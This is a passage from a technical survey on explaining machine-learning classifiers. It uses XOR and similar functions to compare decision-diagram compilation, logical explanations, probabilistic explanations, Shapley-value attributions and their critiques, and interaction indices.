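2. From 0, the output will be 0 whatever x3 is. From 2.10, it will be 1 whatever x3 is. From 0.95 or 1.15, it will be 1 if x3 = 0 and 0 if x3 = 1.
3. The sums 0.95 and 1.15 behave alike from here on, so they can share one node for x3. The other two lead straight to a label.

The finished diagram has one node for x1, two for x2 and one for x3. The same procedure works for naive Bayes, with log-odds in place of weights.

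If few sums behave alike, there is little to merge, and the number of nodes can grow in proportion to 2^(n/2). With whole-number weights, the sum can take only a limited number of values, so the number of nodes is at most proportional to n times the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. In the example, weights of 1, 1 and −1 with a threshold of 1 give the same outputs. In general, rounding the weights may change some outputs.

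### Compiling a network

A neuron with a threshold outputs 0 or 1, so its diagram can feed into the diagrams of the next layer. In the network that computes XOR as OR minus AND, the output unit is 1 if the OR unit is 1 and the AND unit is 0. A compiler combines the diagrams of the two hidden units accordingly:

- If x1 = 0, the OR unit outputs x2 and the AND unit outputs 0, so the network outputs x2.
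- If x1 = 1, the OR unit outputs 1 and the AND unit outputs x2, so the network outputs the opposite of x2.

This gives the three-node diagram for XOR. Once all equivalent nodes are merged, a function has only one OBDD for a given order of the attributes. Two threshold networks with different weights but the same truth table therefore compile to the same diagram, so an interaction is easier to see in the diagram than in the weights.

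The catch is that combining two diagrams can produce one as large as the product of their sizes, and a network requires many such steps. The published cases vary widely:

| Classifier | Binary inputs | Nodes | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, party from votes | 16 | 630 | 91.0% |
| Convolutional network, digit 0 or 1 | 256 | 5,900 | 98.7% |
| Convolutional network, digit 1 or 2 | 256 | 1,298 | 98.2% |
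| The same, trained from another random start | 256 | 203 | 96.9% |
| Binarized network, ten digits | 9 | 288 | 12.2% |
| Binarized network, ten digits | 16 | 18,864 | 28.6% |
| Binarized network, ten digits | 36 | 152,830,875 | 27.1% |
| Binarized network, ten digits | 64 | none after 8 hours | 49.2% |

Shi and colleagues compiled the convolutional networks into sentential decision diagrams, a generalization of OBDDs that can be exponentially smaller. They trained the networks with smooth activation functions, then replaced these with thresholds before compiling. The diagrams are therefore exact for the altered networks but not for the networks as trained.

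The binarized networks come from *BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021). Their weights are all −1 or +1, so each hidden unit only tests whether at least k of its n inputs match the signs of their weights. A diagram for this test needs only about k·(n − k) nodes. Even so, the only networks that Zhang and colleagues could compile over the whole input space were too small to recognise digits. The networks with 256 inputs compiled easily, so the number of inputs alone does not explain the difference. Each of their neurons had at most nine inputs, whereas each unit in the binarized networks was connected to the whole previous layer.

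For larger binarized networks, with up to 784 inputs and 88% accuracy, Zhang and colleagues compiled decision diagrams that cover only inputs differing from a given image in a few pixels. Compilation always succeeded for up to four changed pixels, but with six it succeeded in only 48 of 80 cases. Such a diagram cannot reveal interactions among more pixels than are allowed to change.

Even a purely additive classifier can be too large to compile. Shi and colleagues trained single neurons with 256 inputs to tell 0 from 1. Accuracy was 98.6% with two digits of precision in the weights, but with five digits, all ten attempts to compile the neuron ran out of memory.

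A finished diagram can be used to check every input at once, for example to see whether a pixel ever reverses its effect, as both attributes of XOR do. In the network for 0 and 1, Shi and colleagues found that most pixels either could push the decision in only one direction or had no effect. The rest pushed it in different directions for different images, which proves that the network was not just adding up evidence from single pixels. The diagrams for 1 and 2 also show how many pixels must change before the label does. Averaged over all possible inputs, the number was 11.8 for one network and 3.6 for the other, while for parity it is always 1.

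### Abductive and contrastive explanations

*On Efficiently Explaining Graph-Based Classifiers* (Huang, Izza and colleagues, 2021) defines two kinds of logical explanation for a single decision. An abductive explanation, which Shih and colleagues call a prime-implicant explanation, is a minimal set of attributes whose values guarantee the label, whatever values the others take. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of attributes that could change the label if they were free to vary while the others stayed fixed. "Minimal" means that no attribute in the set is superfluous, although a different set with fewer attributes may also qualify.

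For AND at (0,0), x1 = 0 guarantees label 0, and so does x2 = 0. There are thus two abductive explanations with one attribute each. To change the label, both attributes have to change, so the only contrastive explanation is the pair. Here are the explanations for all four inputs:

| Input | AND, abductive | OR, abductive | XOR, abductive | AND, contrastive | OR, contrastive | XOR, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
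| (0,0) | {x1}, {x2} | {x1, x2} | {x1, x2} | {x1, x2} | {x1}, {x2} | {x1}, {x2} |
| (0,1) | {x1} | {x2} | {x1, x2} | {x1} | {x2} | {x1}, {x2} |
| (1,0) | {x2} | {x1} | {x1, x2} | {x2} | {x1} | {x1}, {x2} |
| (1,1) | {x1, x2} | {x1}, {x2} | {x1, x2} | {x1}, {x2} | {x1, x2} | {x1}, {x2} |

Abductive and contrastive explanations determine each other. Each explanation of one kind is a minimal set of attributes that shares at least one with every explanation of the other kind. For XOR, changing either attribute alone changes the label, so both must be fixed to guarantee the label.

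A single explanation doesn't distinguish XOR from AND at (1,1) or from OR at (0,0). Comparing the explanations of all four inputs does, because of the three functions, only XOR needs both attributes for every input. XOR and its complement still have the same four explanations unless these include the attribute values and the label, as in "x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 guarantee label 0".

Nor does the size of an explanation reveal the order of an interaction. Shih and colleagues describe a naive Bayes classifier for university admissions with four attributes: work experience, first application, entrance exam and grades. An applicant with all four in their favour is admitted, and there are three abductive explanations:

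- work experience and grades
- work experience, first application and exam
- first application, exam and grades

The log-odds contain no interactions, so these sets have two or three attributes only because no single attribute is enough to reach the threshold. In the classifier for congressional votes, which is also additive in the log-odds, every abductive explanation contains 9 to 13 of the 16 votes.

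The values in an explanation are more informative than its size. Every explanation for an admission contains only favourable values, and every explanation for a rejection only unfavourable ones. For XOR, some explanations of label 1 contain x1 = 1 and others contain x1 = 0, which is a sign of an interaction, as it was in the prime implicants.

An abductive explanation can also be small. For one image of a 0, Shi and colleagues found that three white pixels guaranteed the network's label. They filled in the other 253 pixels so that the image looked like a 1, and the network still classified it as a 0. A classifier that computed the parity of the 256 pixels would need all of them in every explanation.

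### Computing an explanation from a tree or diagram

Huang and colleagues find an abductive explanation by freeing one attribute after another and checking whether a different label becomes reachable. An earlier example was a tree that tests an irrelevant attribute x3 at the root and then repeats the XOR tree in both branches. For x1 = 1, x2 = 0 and x3 = 0, the procedure is:

1. Free x3. Both branches at the root are now open, but both lead to label 1, so x3 can stay free.
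2. Free x1 as well. The leaf for x1 = 0 and x2 = 0 becomes reachable, and its label is 0, so x1 has to be fixed again.
3. Free x2 instead. The leaf for x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 becomes reachable, and its label is also 0, so x2 has to be fixed too.

The result is {x1, x2}, although the path through the tree contains all three attributes. Each check takes a single pass through the tree or diagram, so the procedure is fast.

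Finding all explanations is harder. De Colnet and Marquis prove that an algorithm can list the prime implicants of a whole function from its diagram in reasonable time per result. An equally efficient algorithm for listing the explanations of a single input would answer a long-standing question about a more general problem. The single-input case may be harder partly because these results measure running time against the length of the list, which is usually much shorter for a single input.

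Explanations can show that a classifier has not learned the rule it was supposed to learn. In the parity5+5 benchmark used by Huang and colleagues, the label is the parity of five attributes, and five others are irrelevant. A classifier that had learned this rule could have a diagram of nine nodes, and each input would have one abductive explanation with five attributes and five contrastive explanations with one attribute each. Huang and colleagues explained a rule list learned from data, which had 80% accuracy and a diagram of 71 nodes. Its abductive explanations contained 5.9 attributes on average, so at least some of them included irrelevant attributes, and one input had 11 explanations.

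An attribute that appears in no abductive explanation is logically irrelevant to the decision, and researchers disagree about whether its Shapley value should therefore be zero. Logical explanations don't score attributes, and they treat an attribute that matters in one case out of a million the same as one that matters half the time.

### Explanations that hold with some probability

A probabilistic explanation is a set of attributes that makes the label likely instead of certain. Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, measure the relevance of a set K by drawing a random input and then a second one that has the same values for the attributes in K. The relevance is the probability that the classifier gives both the same label. With uniformly distributed inputs, it is:

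| Attributes in K | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 62.5% | 62.5% | 50% |
| one | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| both | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For parity of any number of attributes, leaving out a single one lowers the relevance from 100% to 50%, the same as when no attributes are known. This follows from the Fourier expansion. If the labels are −1 and +1, the relevance is (1 + W)/2, where W is the sum of the squared weights of all products that use only attributes in K, including the constant. AND of two attributes has four weights of 1/2 in absolute value, so W grows from 1/4 to 1/2 to 1 as attributes are added to K. Parity has a single nonzero weight, on the product of all its attributes, so W stays 0 until K contains them all.

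Relevance can also be calculated for one particular input. At (1,1), AND and XOR are again hard to tell apart. If only x1 = 1 is known, the chance of getting the same label is 50% under both rules. The chances differ only if neither attribute is known: 25% for AND and 50% for XOR.

A greedy search, which keeps adding the attribute that raises the relevance most, fails on parity for the same reason as a greedy tree. In experiments by Koriche and Bounia with hidden parities of two or more attributes, the greedy search found the best set in only 7 of 120 runs. Their method, the spectral explainer, succeeded in all 130 of its runs.

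The spectral explainer searches for products with large Fourier weights by deciding, one attribute at a time, whether the product contains that attribute. At each step it estimates the combined squared weight of all products that fit the decisions so far, and drops the options with little weight. It computes these estimates from pairs of inputs that agree on all attributes not yet decided. Only a few options can remain at each step because the squared weights add up to 1. For XOR, the products that contain s1 have all the squared weight, so the method detects x1 at the first step even though x1 has no information gain. It can do this because the estimate includes interactions with attributes not yet decided.

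Koriche and Bounia also built a function they call the Synergy Trap. Its label is 1 if a decoy attribute is 1, and otherwise the parity of several other attributes. Only the decoy raises the relevance on its own. When the parity had at least two attributes, the greedy search stopped after finding the decoy in 28 of 30 runs. The spectral explainer found the complete set every time.

On real data the difference was much smaller. Koriche and Bounia trained neural networks on nine datasets with 8 to 20 binary attributes and looked for the best sets of one to five attributes. The spectral explainer found the optimum in 246 of 270 runs. The greedy search found it in 211 and never fell more than 1.8 percentage points short. On the datasets reported in detail, the spectral explainer took between 4 and 41 minutes to find a set of five, while the greedy search took a fraction of a second. With about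 60 attributes, the spectral explainer took hours and its guarantee was meaningless. Greedy selection therefore seems adequate for a first look, as long as nobody takes its result as evidence that there are no parity-like interactions.

These results also assume that the attributes are independent. The best three-attribute explanation for the network trained on COMPAS data contains both "older than 31" and "younger than 25". The calculation therefore gives weight to impossible cases in which a person is both.

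### Explaining additive networks with interactions

Most networks are too large to compile, but a program called a verifier can still check individual explanations. It determines whether a network's label can change when certain inputs vary within given limits. The number of checks needed to find the smallest explanation depends on how the attributes interact.

In an additive network, each attribute has its own small network, and the score is the sum of their outputs. For each attribute, one can calculate how far the score could move towards the threshold if that attribute were free to take any value. The label cannot change as long as these shifts, added up over the freed attributes, are less than the score's distance from the threshold. Freeing the attributes with the smallest shifts first therefore gives the smallest explanation. Take AND, with the score x1 + x2 − 1.5 and a threshold of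 0. At (1,1) the score is 0.5 and freeing either attribute could lower it by 1, so both must stay fixed. At (0,0) the score is −1.5 and freeing either attribute could raise it by 1, so one can be free but not both. The number of checks grows linearly with the number of attributes.

Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, studied what happens when such networks contain interactions. The score of their any-order additive network is

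F(x) = b + the sum of f_T(x_T) over a chosen collection of sets T

where each f_T is a small network that receives only the attributes in T. The order of the network is the size of its largest set. A sufficient explanation guarantees the label as an abductive explanation does, except that the free attributes may move only a limited distance from their actual values. The aim is to find a sufficient explanation with as few attributes as possible.

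Refaeli and colleagues prove that at some fixed order this problem becomes as hard as for unrestricted networks. It is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, because solving it means deciding whether some set of attributes works for every possible completion. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can always solve it with polynomially many verifier calls. The proof turns a set of rules into a network. Each rule becomes a component that outputs 1 if its conditions hold, and b is −1/2, so the score is positive if at least one rule applies. The order is the number of conditions in the longest rule. The theorem does not specify how large the order has to be, so it leaves open whether pairwise interactions are enough to make the problem this hard.

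The difficulty arises when components share attributes. In an example by Refaeli and colleagues, the score is f12(x1, x2) + f23(x2, x3), and the input to explain is x1 = 1, x2 = 0, x3 = 1. With x1 and x3 fixed, the components have these values:

| x2 | f12 | f23 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The effects of x2 cancel, so {x1, x3} is a sufficient explanation. One has to consider both components together to see this, because f23 on its own could fall by 5, which is more than the score of 1.

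Refaeli and colleagues describe two ways to make the problem manageable again. One is to require a strongly sufficient explanation, which must guarantee the label even if each component receives its own copy of every free attribute. In the example, f12 could then receive x2 = 0 while f23 receives x2 = 1, which gives a score of −4, so {x1, x3} no longer qualifies. Every strongly sufficient explanation is also sufficient in the ordinary sense, but it may include more attributes than necessary. The advantage is that the components' losses add up again. A verifier calculates bounds on them, and an optimization program selects the fewest attributes to fix.

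The alternative is to limit how components overlap. The method merges components that share an attribute, directly or through a chain of others, into one group. In the example, all three attributes fall into the same group, and freeing x2 correctly carries no penalty. If every group is small, the method finds the smallest ordinary explanation in a linear number of rounds of checks.

In the experiments, Refaeli and colleagues used nine tabular datasets and networks with pairwise interactions. They compared their methods with two greedy ones, which start with all attributes and remove any that the verifier shows to be unnecessary. The table gives the average share of attributes in an explanation for five datasets, with the better of the two greedy results:

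| Dataset | All pairs, strongly sufficient | All pairs, greedy | Small groups, smallest | Small groups, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 25.7% | 45.2% | 19.5% | 23.7% |
| California Housing | 19.7% | 16.0% | 15.7% | 15.8% |
| COMPAS | 50.6% | 39.9% | 19.7% | 23.7% |
| German Credit | 64.9% | 73.9% | 31.3% | 54.8% |
| HELOC | 38.4% | 72.0% | 21.1% | 55.2% |

Strongly sufficient explanations were the smallest on four of the nine datasets. On COMPAS they were clearly larger than the greedy ones because their definition is stricter. They were faster to compute on eight datasets, taking about a minute instead of more than half an hour on Adult. With small groups, the method of Refaeli and colleagues gave the smallest explanations on all nine datasets and was the fastest on seven. The largest differences may be exaggerated, however. The greedy runs on HELOC with all pairs took almost exactly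 an hour on average, which suggests that a time limit stopped many of them before they had removed everything they could.

Restricting the interactions to small groups lowered accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points compared with allowing all pairs, so most pairwise interactions were unnecessary on these datasets. Higher-order interactions raised accuracy slightly on the Bike Sharing data, from 91.6% with pairs to 93.0% with sets of four, but at order four the method often had trouble finishing.

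These guarantees apply only to additive networks. For other networks, Refaeli and colleagues suggest detecting the important interactions, training an additive network that contains exactly those, and explaining that network instead. As with a surrogate tree, the explanation then describes the substitute. If the detection step misses an XOR, the substitute cannot represent it, and the verifier will certify explanations of a model that lacks it.

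## What scores for single attributes show of an interaction

Many explanations score each attribute instead of giving a rule or a guarantee. These scores are easy to plot and feasible to compute for large models, but they reduce an interaction to separate numbers for single attributes. For XOR with four equally frequent inputs, we can calculate every score exactly and see what information about the interaction is lost.

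### Four summaries of one model

Suppose a classifier computes XOR without error. There are four common ways to summarise the role of x1:

- The correlation between x1 and the label.
- Partial dependence, which sets x1 to the same value in every case, leaves the other attributes as they are and averages the model's outputs. The curve shows this average for each value of x1.
- A linear surrogate, which fits a constant plus one weight per attribute to the model's outputs. The weight of x1 is its score.
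- Permutation importance, which shuffles the values of x1 among the cases and measures how much the error rate rises.

Here they are for XOR, for AND and for a model that simply returns x1:

| Summary of x1 | Label = x1 | AND | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the label | 1 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Partial dependence at x1 = 0 and x1 = 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Weight in the linear surrogate | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
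| Permutation importance | 50 points | 25 points | 50 points |

The first three depend on the average effect of x1, so for XOR they give the same result as for an irrelevant attribute. The surrogate accounts for none of the variance of XOR, compared with two thirds for AND. This poor fit is at least a warning, but someone who sees only the weights will miss it.

Shuffling x1 gives it the wrong value in half the cases, and for XOR every wrong value flips the prediction, so the error rate rises from 0 to 50%. This shows that the model depends on x1, but not that the effect of x1 depends on x2, since x1 gets the same score in a model that just returns x1. Shuffling both columns, independently of each other, can reveal the interaction. If a model is additive and its attributes are independent, the increases in squared error from shuffling each column alone add up to the increase from shuffling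 both. For XOR, all three increases are 0.5, so the model is not additive.

Whether an attribute's curve is flat also depends on how the inputs are distributed. In the biased-coin example, x2 is 1 in 90% of cases. The partial dependence of x1 then falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and its surrogate weight is −0.8, while x2 still has a flat curve and a weight of zero. Permutation importance is 50 points for x1 and 18 for x2. The score for x2 is lower because most of its values are 1, so shuffling changes few of them.

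A partial dependence curve is an average of lines, one for each case. For XOR, a case's line rises from 0 to 1 if x2 is 0 and falls from 1 to 0 if x2 is 1. The interaction is obvious when the lines are drawn separately, as individual conditional expectation curves.

Local surrogates, such as those the tool LIME fits, give more weight to inputs close to the one being explained. Suppose the input being explained is (0,1) and has a weight of 1, while its two neighbours have weights of 1/3 each and the opposite corner has 1/9. The fitted coefficients for XOR are then −0.5 for x1 and +0.5 for x2. With equal weights, both would be zero, and as the neighbours' weights shrink, the coefficients approach −1 and +1. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the choice of neighbourhood as one of five choices that determine what a score means but that users rarely see.

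### Value functions and Shapley values

Another approach is to reveal the attributes one at a time and credit each with the change it causes in the output. But a classifier has no output until every attribute has a value, as *Shapley Revisited* (2025) notes in defining the score that the tool SHAP approximates. A value function v(S) therefore specifies an output for when only the attributes in the set S are known. Commonly, this is the classifier's average output when those attributes are fixed at their actual values and the rest vary.

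The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game, is an attribute's average contribution over all orders in which the attributes can be revealed. For attribute i out of n, it is

φᵢ = sum over all sets S without i of |S|!·(n − |S| − 1)!/n! · (v(S with i) − v(S))

where |S| is the number of attributes in S. For XOR at (0,1), v is 0.5 if nothing is known, 0.5 if either attribute is known and 1 if both are. There are two orders:

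1. If x1 comes first, it contributes 0 and x2 contributes 0.5.
2. If x2 comes first, it contributes 0 and x1 contributes 0.5.

Each attribute therefore has a Shapley value of +1/4. At an input with label 0, the last step lowers the value from 0.5 to 0, and each attribute gets −1/4. The scores always add up to the output minus the average output.

The additive model (1 − x1 + x2)/2 also outputs 1 at (0,1) and 0.5 on average. Learning that x1 is 0 raises its expected output by 1/4 whether or not x2 is known, and learning that x2 is 1 does the same. So the scores are again +1/4 and +1/4, and a reader cannot tell from them alone which of the two models they explain.

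| Input | XOR output | XOR scores (x1, x2) | Additive output | Additive scores (x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | −1/4, −1/4 | 1/2 | +1/4, −1/4 |
| (0,1) | 1 | +1/4, +1/4 | 1 | +1/4, +1/4 |
| (1,0) | 1 | +1/4, +1/4 | 0 | −1/4, −1/4 |
| (1,1) | 0 | −1/4, −1/4 | 1/2 | −1/4, +1/4 |

A common summary of a whole model is the average absolute Shapley value of each attribute. It is 1/4 for both attributes in both models, so it doesn't distinguish the models either.

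With only x1 known at (0,1), the value function v is 0.5 for XOR and 0.75 for the additive model, but this difference disappears when the Shapley value averages over the orders. That is why *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) warns that individual Shapley values cannot reveal synergies or redundancies. One remedy is to split the score into levels according to how many other attributes are already known, as *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes* (2020) does. For x1 at (0,1), the two levels contribute 0 and 1/4 for XOR but 1/8 and 1/8 for the additive model.

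Parity makes the scores smaller as well as ambiguous. With n attributes, v stays at 0.5 until the last attribute is known. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) uses this property in its proofs for n = 3. Each attribute comes last in 1/n of the orders, so its score is plus or minus 1/(2n), which is plus or minus 0.05 with ten attributes.

### Comparing scores across inputs

The table of scores does show a sign of the interaction. For XOR, the score of x1 at x1 = 0 is −1/4 when x2 is 0 and +1/4 when x2 is 1. For the additive model, it is +1/4 in both cases. A dependence plot shows this for many inputs at once by plotting the Shapley value of x1 against the value of x1. Two Shapley values appear at each value of x1 for XOR, while only one appears for the additive model.

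With independent attributes, the Shapley value of x1 is its main effect plus half of each pairwise interaction it takes part in, a third of each three-way interaction, and so on, where these effects are the terms of the functional ANOVA. Vertical spread therefore appears if and only if x1 takes part in some interaction. For AND, the score at x1 = 1 is either 1/8 or 3/8. It keeps its sign because the main effect is larger than half the interaction. XOR has no main effect, so the score changes sign.

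*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) shows that in a linear model, the Shapley value of an attribute is its weight times its deviation from the mean, whatever the values of the other attributes. The scores therefore have no spread among cases with the same value of that attribute. A logistic regression and a set of boosted trees can be equally accurate, but only the trees' scores can reflect an interaction.

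Spread in an attribute's score is weaker evidence of an interaction when attributes are correlated. Suppose the function is again x1 + x2, both attributes are fair and agree 90% of the time, and the value function averages over the cases that share the known values. At (1,1), x1 contributes 0.9 if it comes first but only 0.1 if it comes second, because knowing that x2 = 1 already makes x1 = 1 likely. Its score is the average, 0.5. At (1,0), it contributes 0.9 in either order, so its score is 0.9. The score for x1 = 1 therefore varies even though the attributes don't interact. A value function that ignores the correlation gives 0.5 at both inputs.

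The plot also doesn't show which attributes x1 interacts with. For XOR, colouring the points by x2 separates the two heights perfectly. For parity of three attributes, both colours appear at both heights, because the score of x1 depends on x2 and x3 together. Separating the heights then requires colouring the points by x2 XOR x3, which a reader would only try if they already suspected this interaction.

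### Baselines and Integrated Gradients

Instead of averaging over unknown attributes, a value function can set them to a fixed baseline. Here are the resulting Shapley values for XOR at (1,1):

| Baseline | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) | −1 | 0 |
| (1,0) | 0 | −1 |
| (1,1) | 0 | 0 |
| Average | −1/4 | −1/4 |

With the baseline (0,0), each attribute contributes +1 if it changes first and −1 if it changes second, so both scores average to zero. With (0,1), only x1 changes, so the whole drop in output is attributed to it. All of these scores are calculated correctly, and they differ because they measure the change from different baselines. Sarpong and Commey consider the question of which of two disagreeing methods is correct to be usually ill-posed. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations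 of the same prediction was below 0.5.

Integrated Gradients is a baseline method for neural networks. It averages the slope of the output with respect to each attribute along a straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies this average by the attribute's total change. The scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) applied the method to a network representing XOR, with a baseline of zeros, and the inputs (0,0) and (1,1) got identical scores.

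Exclusive-or can be written as x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2. Its slope with respect to x1 is 1 − 2·x2, which falls steadily from +1 to −1 on the way from (0,0) to (1,1) and averages zero. The same is true of x2, so both attributes score zero at (1,1). They also score zero at (0,0), because that point is the baseline. The scores therefore don't distinguish an input where both attributes are absent from one where their effects cancel. Janizek and colleagues introduced Integrated Hessians, a score for pairs, to tell these cases apart.

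At (0,1), the scores are 0 for x1 and 1 for x2. Any attribute that equals its baseline value gets a score of 0, even if changing it would flip the label, as changing x1 would here.

Integrated Gradients also depends on the classifier's outputs between the binary inputs, even though such intermediate inputs never occur. The formula x1 + x2 − 2·x1²·x2 has the same truth table as exclusive-or, because 0 and 1 are their own squares, but at (1,1) Integrated Gradients gives x1 a score of −1/3 and x2 a score of +1/3.

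### Logically relevant attributes with a score of zero

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) checked SHAP against exact Shapley values. The two almost never ranked the attributes in the same order. The exact values also disagreed with logic, which seemed to them the more serious problem.

An attribute is relevant to a decision if it appears in at least one abductive explanation, a minimal set of attributes whose values guarantee the label. An irrelevant attribute can have a nonzero Shapley value, and a relevant one can have a value of zero. The first mismatch occurs for AND at (1,0), where x2 = 0 guarantees label 0 and x1 is irrelevant, yet x1 has a score of +1/8. For XOR, relevance and Shapley values agree, since both attributes are relevant at every input and neither score is ever zero.

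The second mismatch appears in a function from *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023). It returns x1 if x3 is 0 and x2 if x3 is 1, so x3 works as a switch. At (1,1,1) the label is 1, and there are two abductive explanations, {x1, x2} and {x2, x3}. All three attributes are therefore relevant. With uniform inputs, the value function is:

| Known attributes | v | v once x3 is also known | Contribution of x3 | Weight |
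|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| x1 | 3/4 | 1/2 | −1/4 | 1/6 |
| x2 | 3/4 | 1 | +1/4 | 1/6 |
| x1 and x2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |

Learning that x3 is 1 makes label 1 less likely if only x1 is known, because x1 then no longer affects the label, and more likely if only x2 is known. The two contributions cancel, so x3 has a Shapley value of zero, while x1 has 0.125 and x2 has 0.375.

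The switch x3 scores zero here because it has no main effect and its interactions with x1 and x2 cancel whenever x1 equals x2. When x1 and x2 differ, its score is plus or minus 1/4, so a dependence plot would show that x3 matters. The same construction works with more attributes, using any non-constant function, a copy of it on new attributes, and a switch that selects between the two. At an input with label 1 where the switch is 1 and both copies receive the same values, the switch is relevant but scores zero.

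Such constructions prove that mismatches exist for arbitrarily many attributes, but not that they are common. For five attributes, Huang and Marques-Silva give a lower bound of 14 functions with this kind of mismatch, out of more than four billion, though they describe their bounds as fairly loose.

Published models are better evidence of how often the problem occurs. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) counts the inputs for which some irrelevant attribute has a larger absolute score than some relevant one. There were 151 among the 768 possible inputs of one decision tree and 82 among the 486 of another. In five decision diagrams built from benchmark data, the share ranged from 11.5% to 33.3% of the inputs tested.

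### Do the two notions answer different questions?

An attribute's Shapley value and its relevance need not agree, because they measure different things. The Shapley value is how much learning the attribute's value changes the expected output, averaged over the orders in which the attributes' values can be learned. The attribute is relevant if its value belongs to some minimal set of attribute values that guarantees the label.

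One of the published trees classifies patients, and it returned label 1 for a patient without petechiae (small spots on the skin). The absence of petechiae scored −0.143 but was irrelevant, while the patient's zone of residence and the absence of vomiting were relevant and scored only 0.045 each. In this tree the presence of petechiae guarantees label 1, so their absence makes that label less likely. The negative score is therefore correct, but the absence of petechiae is not a reason for label 1.

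Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate this reply and reject it. They see no interpretation of the scores that would keep them from misleading people when a decisive attribute scores zero and one that plays no part scores highest. They also point out that earlier advocates promised that any attribute without influence on the prediction would contribute zero. The formal property behind this promise is narrower, since it covers only attributes that never change the value function. In AND at (1,0), it does not cover x1, because learning x1 = 1 first raises the value function from 1/4 to 1/2.

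A harder case for defenders of Shapley values is a model with numerical output in Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. It returns 1 whenever x1 is 1. When x1 is 0, it returns −1/2 if x2 is 0 and 3/2 if x2 is 1. At (1,1), x1 alone guarantees the output, and changing x2 does nothing. Yet x1 scores 0 and x2 scores 0.25:

- If x1 comes first, it raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1.
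- If x2 comes first, it raises the expected output to 1.25, and x1 then lowers it to 1.

The second difference of this model is −2, the same as for XOR. The main effect of x1 at this input is +1/4, and half the interaction is −1/4, so they cancel and x1 scores 0. At (1,0) they have the same sign, and x1 scores 0.5.

The reply seems right that the criticism doesn't refute the values as averages of contributions. But the critics are right that a zero doesn't mean "this attribute did not matter here", although most readers would take it that way. Relevance is the better guide for someone who wants a different decision, because Huang and Marques-Silva prove that an attribute is relevant exactly when it belongs to some minimal set of attributes that can be altered to change the label.

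The dispute remains sharp. In a July 2026 talk, *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Marques-Silva called rigorous explainability with SHAP and similar tools a myth. The blog post *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* takes the opposite view. It accepts many criticisms of such methods, but mostly as guidance for research rather than as a reason to stop using them.

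### Repaired scores

As a remedy, the critics keep the Shapley formula but replace the value function. In the version that Létoffé and colleagues describe, v(S) is 1 if fixing the attributes in S guarantees the answer and 0 otherwise. An attribute's score is the share of orders in which fixing it completes the guarantee, and the score is zero if and only if the attribute is irrelevant. For the switch function at (1,1,1), x2 completes the guarantee in four of the six orders, and x1 and x3 in one each.

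This value function treats all sets that fall short of a guarantee alike. Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, give such sets partial credit. They consider all minimal adversarial examples, which are inputs altered only as much as needed to change the label. Fixing an attribute excludes every example that alters it. Their AxFi scores measure how many more examples are excluded when each attribute is fixed, averaged either over the orders in which attributes can be fixed, as in the Shapley value, or equally over all sets of other attributes, as in the Banzhaf index. The scores can be calculated in polynomial time for decision trees.

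The switch function has two minimal adversarial examples at (1,1,1). One changes x2, and the other changes x1 and x3 together.

| Attribute | Ordinary Shapley value | Score based on guarantees | AxFi, Shapley version |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.125 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| x2 | 0.375 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| x3 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/4 |

The tool nuSHAP estimates the scores based on guarantees. Létoffé and colleagues compared its rankings with SHAP's on ten tabular datasets and on images of handwritten digits, using a measure of overlap that ranges from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to the top ranks. They conclude that the two sets of rankings are essentially uncorrelated. This fits the results for the digits, where the average overlap was 0.0, and for several of the tables, but the average was 0.84 on the iris data and about 0.7 on a dataset whose label comes from a larger version of the switch function.

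Low overlap shows that the tools measure different things, but it doesn't show which is more useful. The guarantees in this experiment are also limited, because nuSHAP checked them only against the inputs that SHAP had sampled. With many attributes, fixing a few may leave hardly any sampled inputs that could contradict a supposed guarantee.

The repaired scores are worse than ordinary Shapley values for finding interactions. For XOR, only both attributes together guarantee the label, so each scores 1/2 at every input. The AxFi scores are also 1/2, because there are two minimal adversarial examples and each attribute excludes one. The additive model (1 − x1 + x2)/2 has the same scores at all four inputs, since changing either attribute always changes its output. The repaired scores therefore lack the sign change that revealed XOR in the ordinary Shapley values, and their dependence plots are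 the same for both models.

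## Interaction indices from cooperative game theory

Scores for single attributes have to divide each interaction among the attributes involved, which hides it. An interaction index instead gives a set of attributes its own score. The usual indices apply the second difference to the value function v, which gives the model's output when only some attributes are known.

### The Möbius coefficient

Let i and j be two attributes, and let T be a set of other attributes whose values are already known. The second difference is then

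v(T with i and j) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T)

It is positive if learning both values raises the output by more than the two separate increases combined. If T is empty, this is the Möbius coefficient of the pair. For any set S, the Möbius coefficient is

m(S) = sum over all subsets T of S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T)

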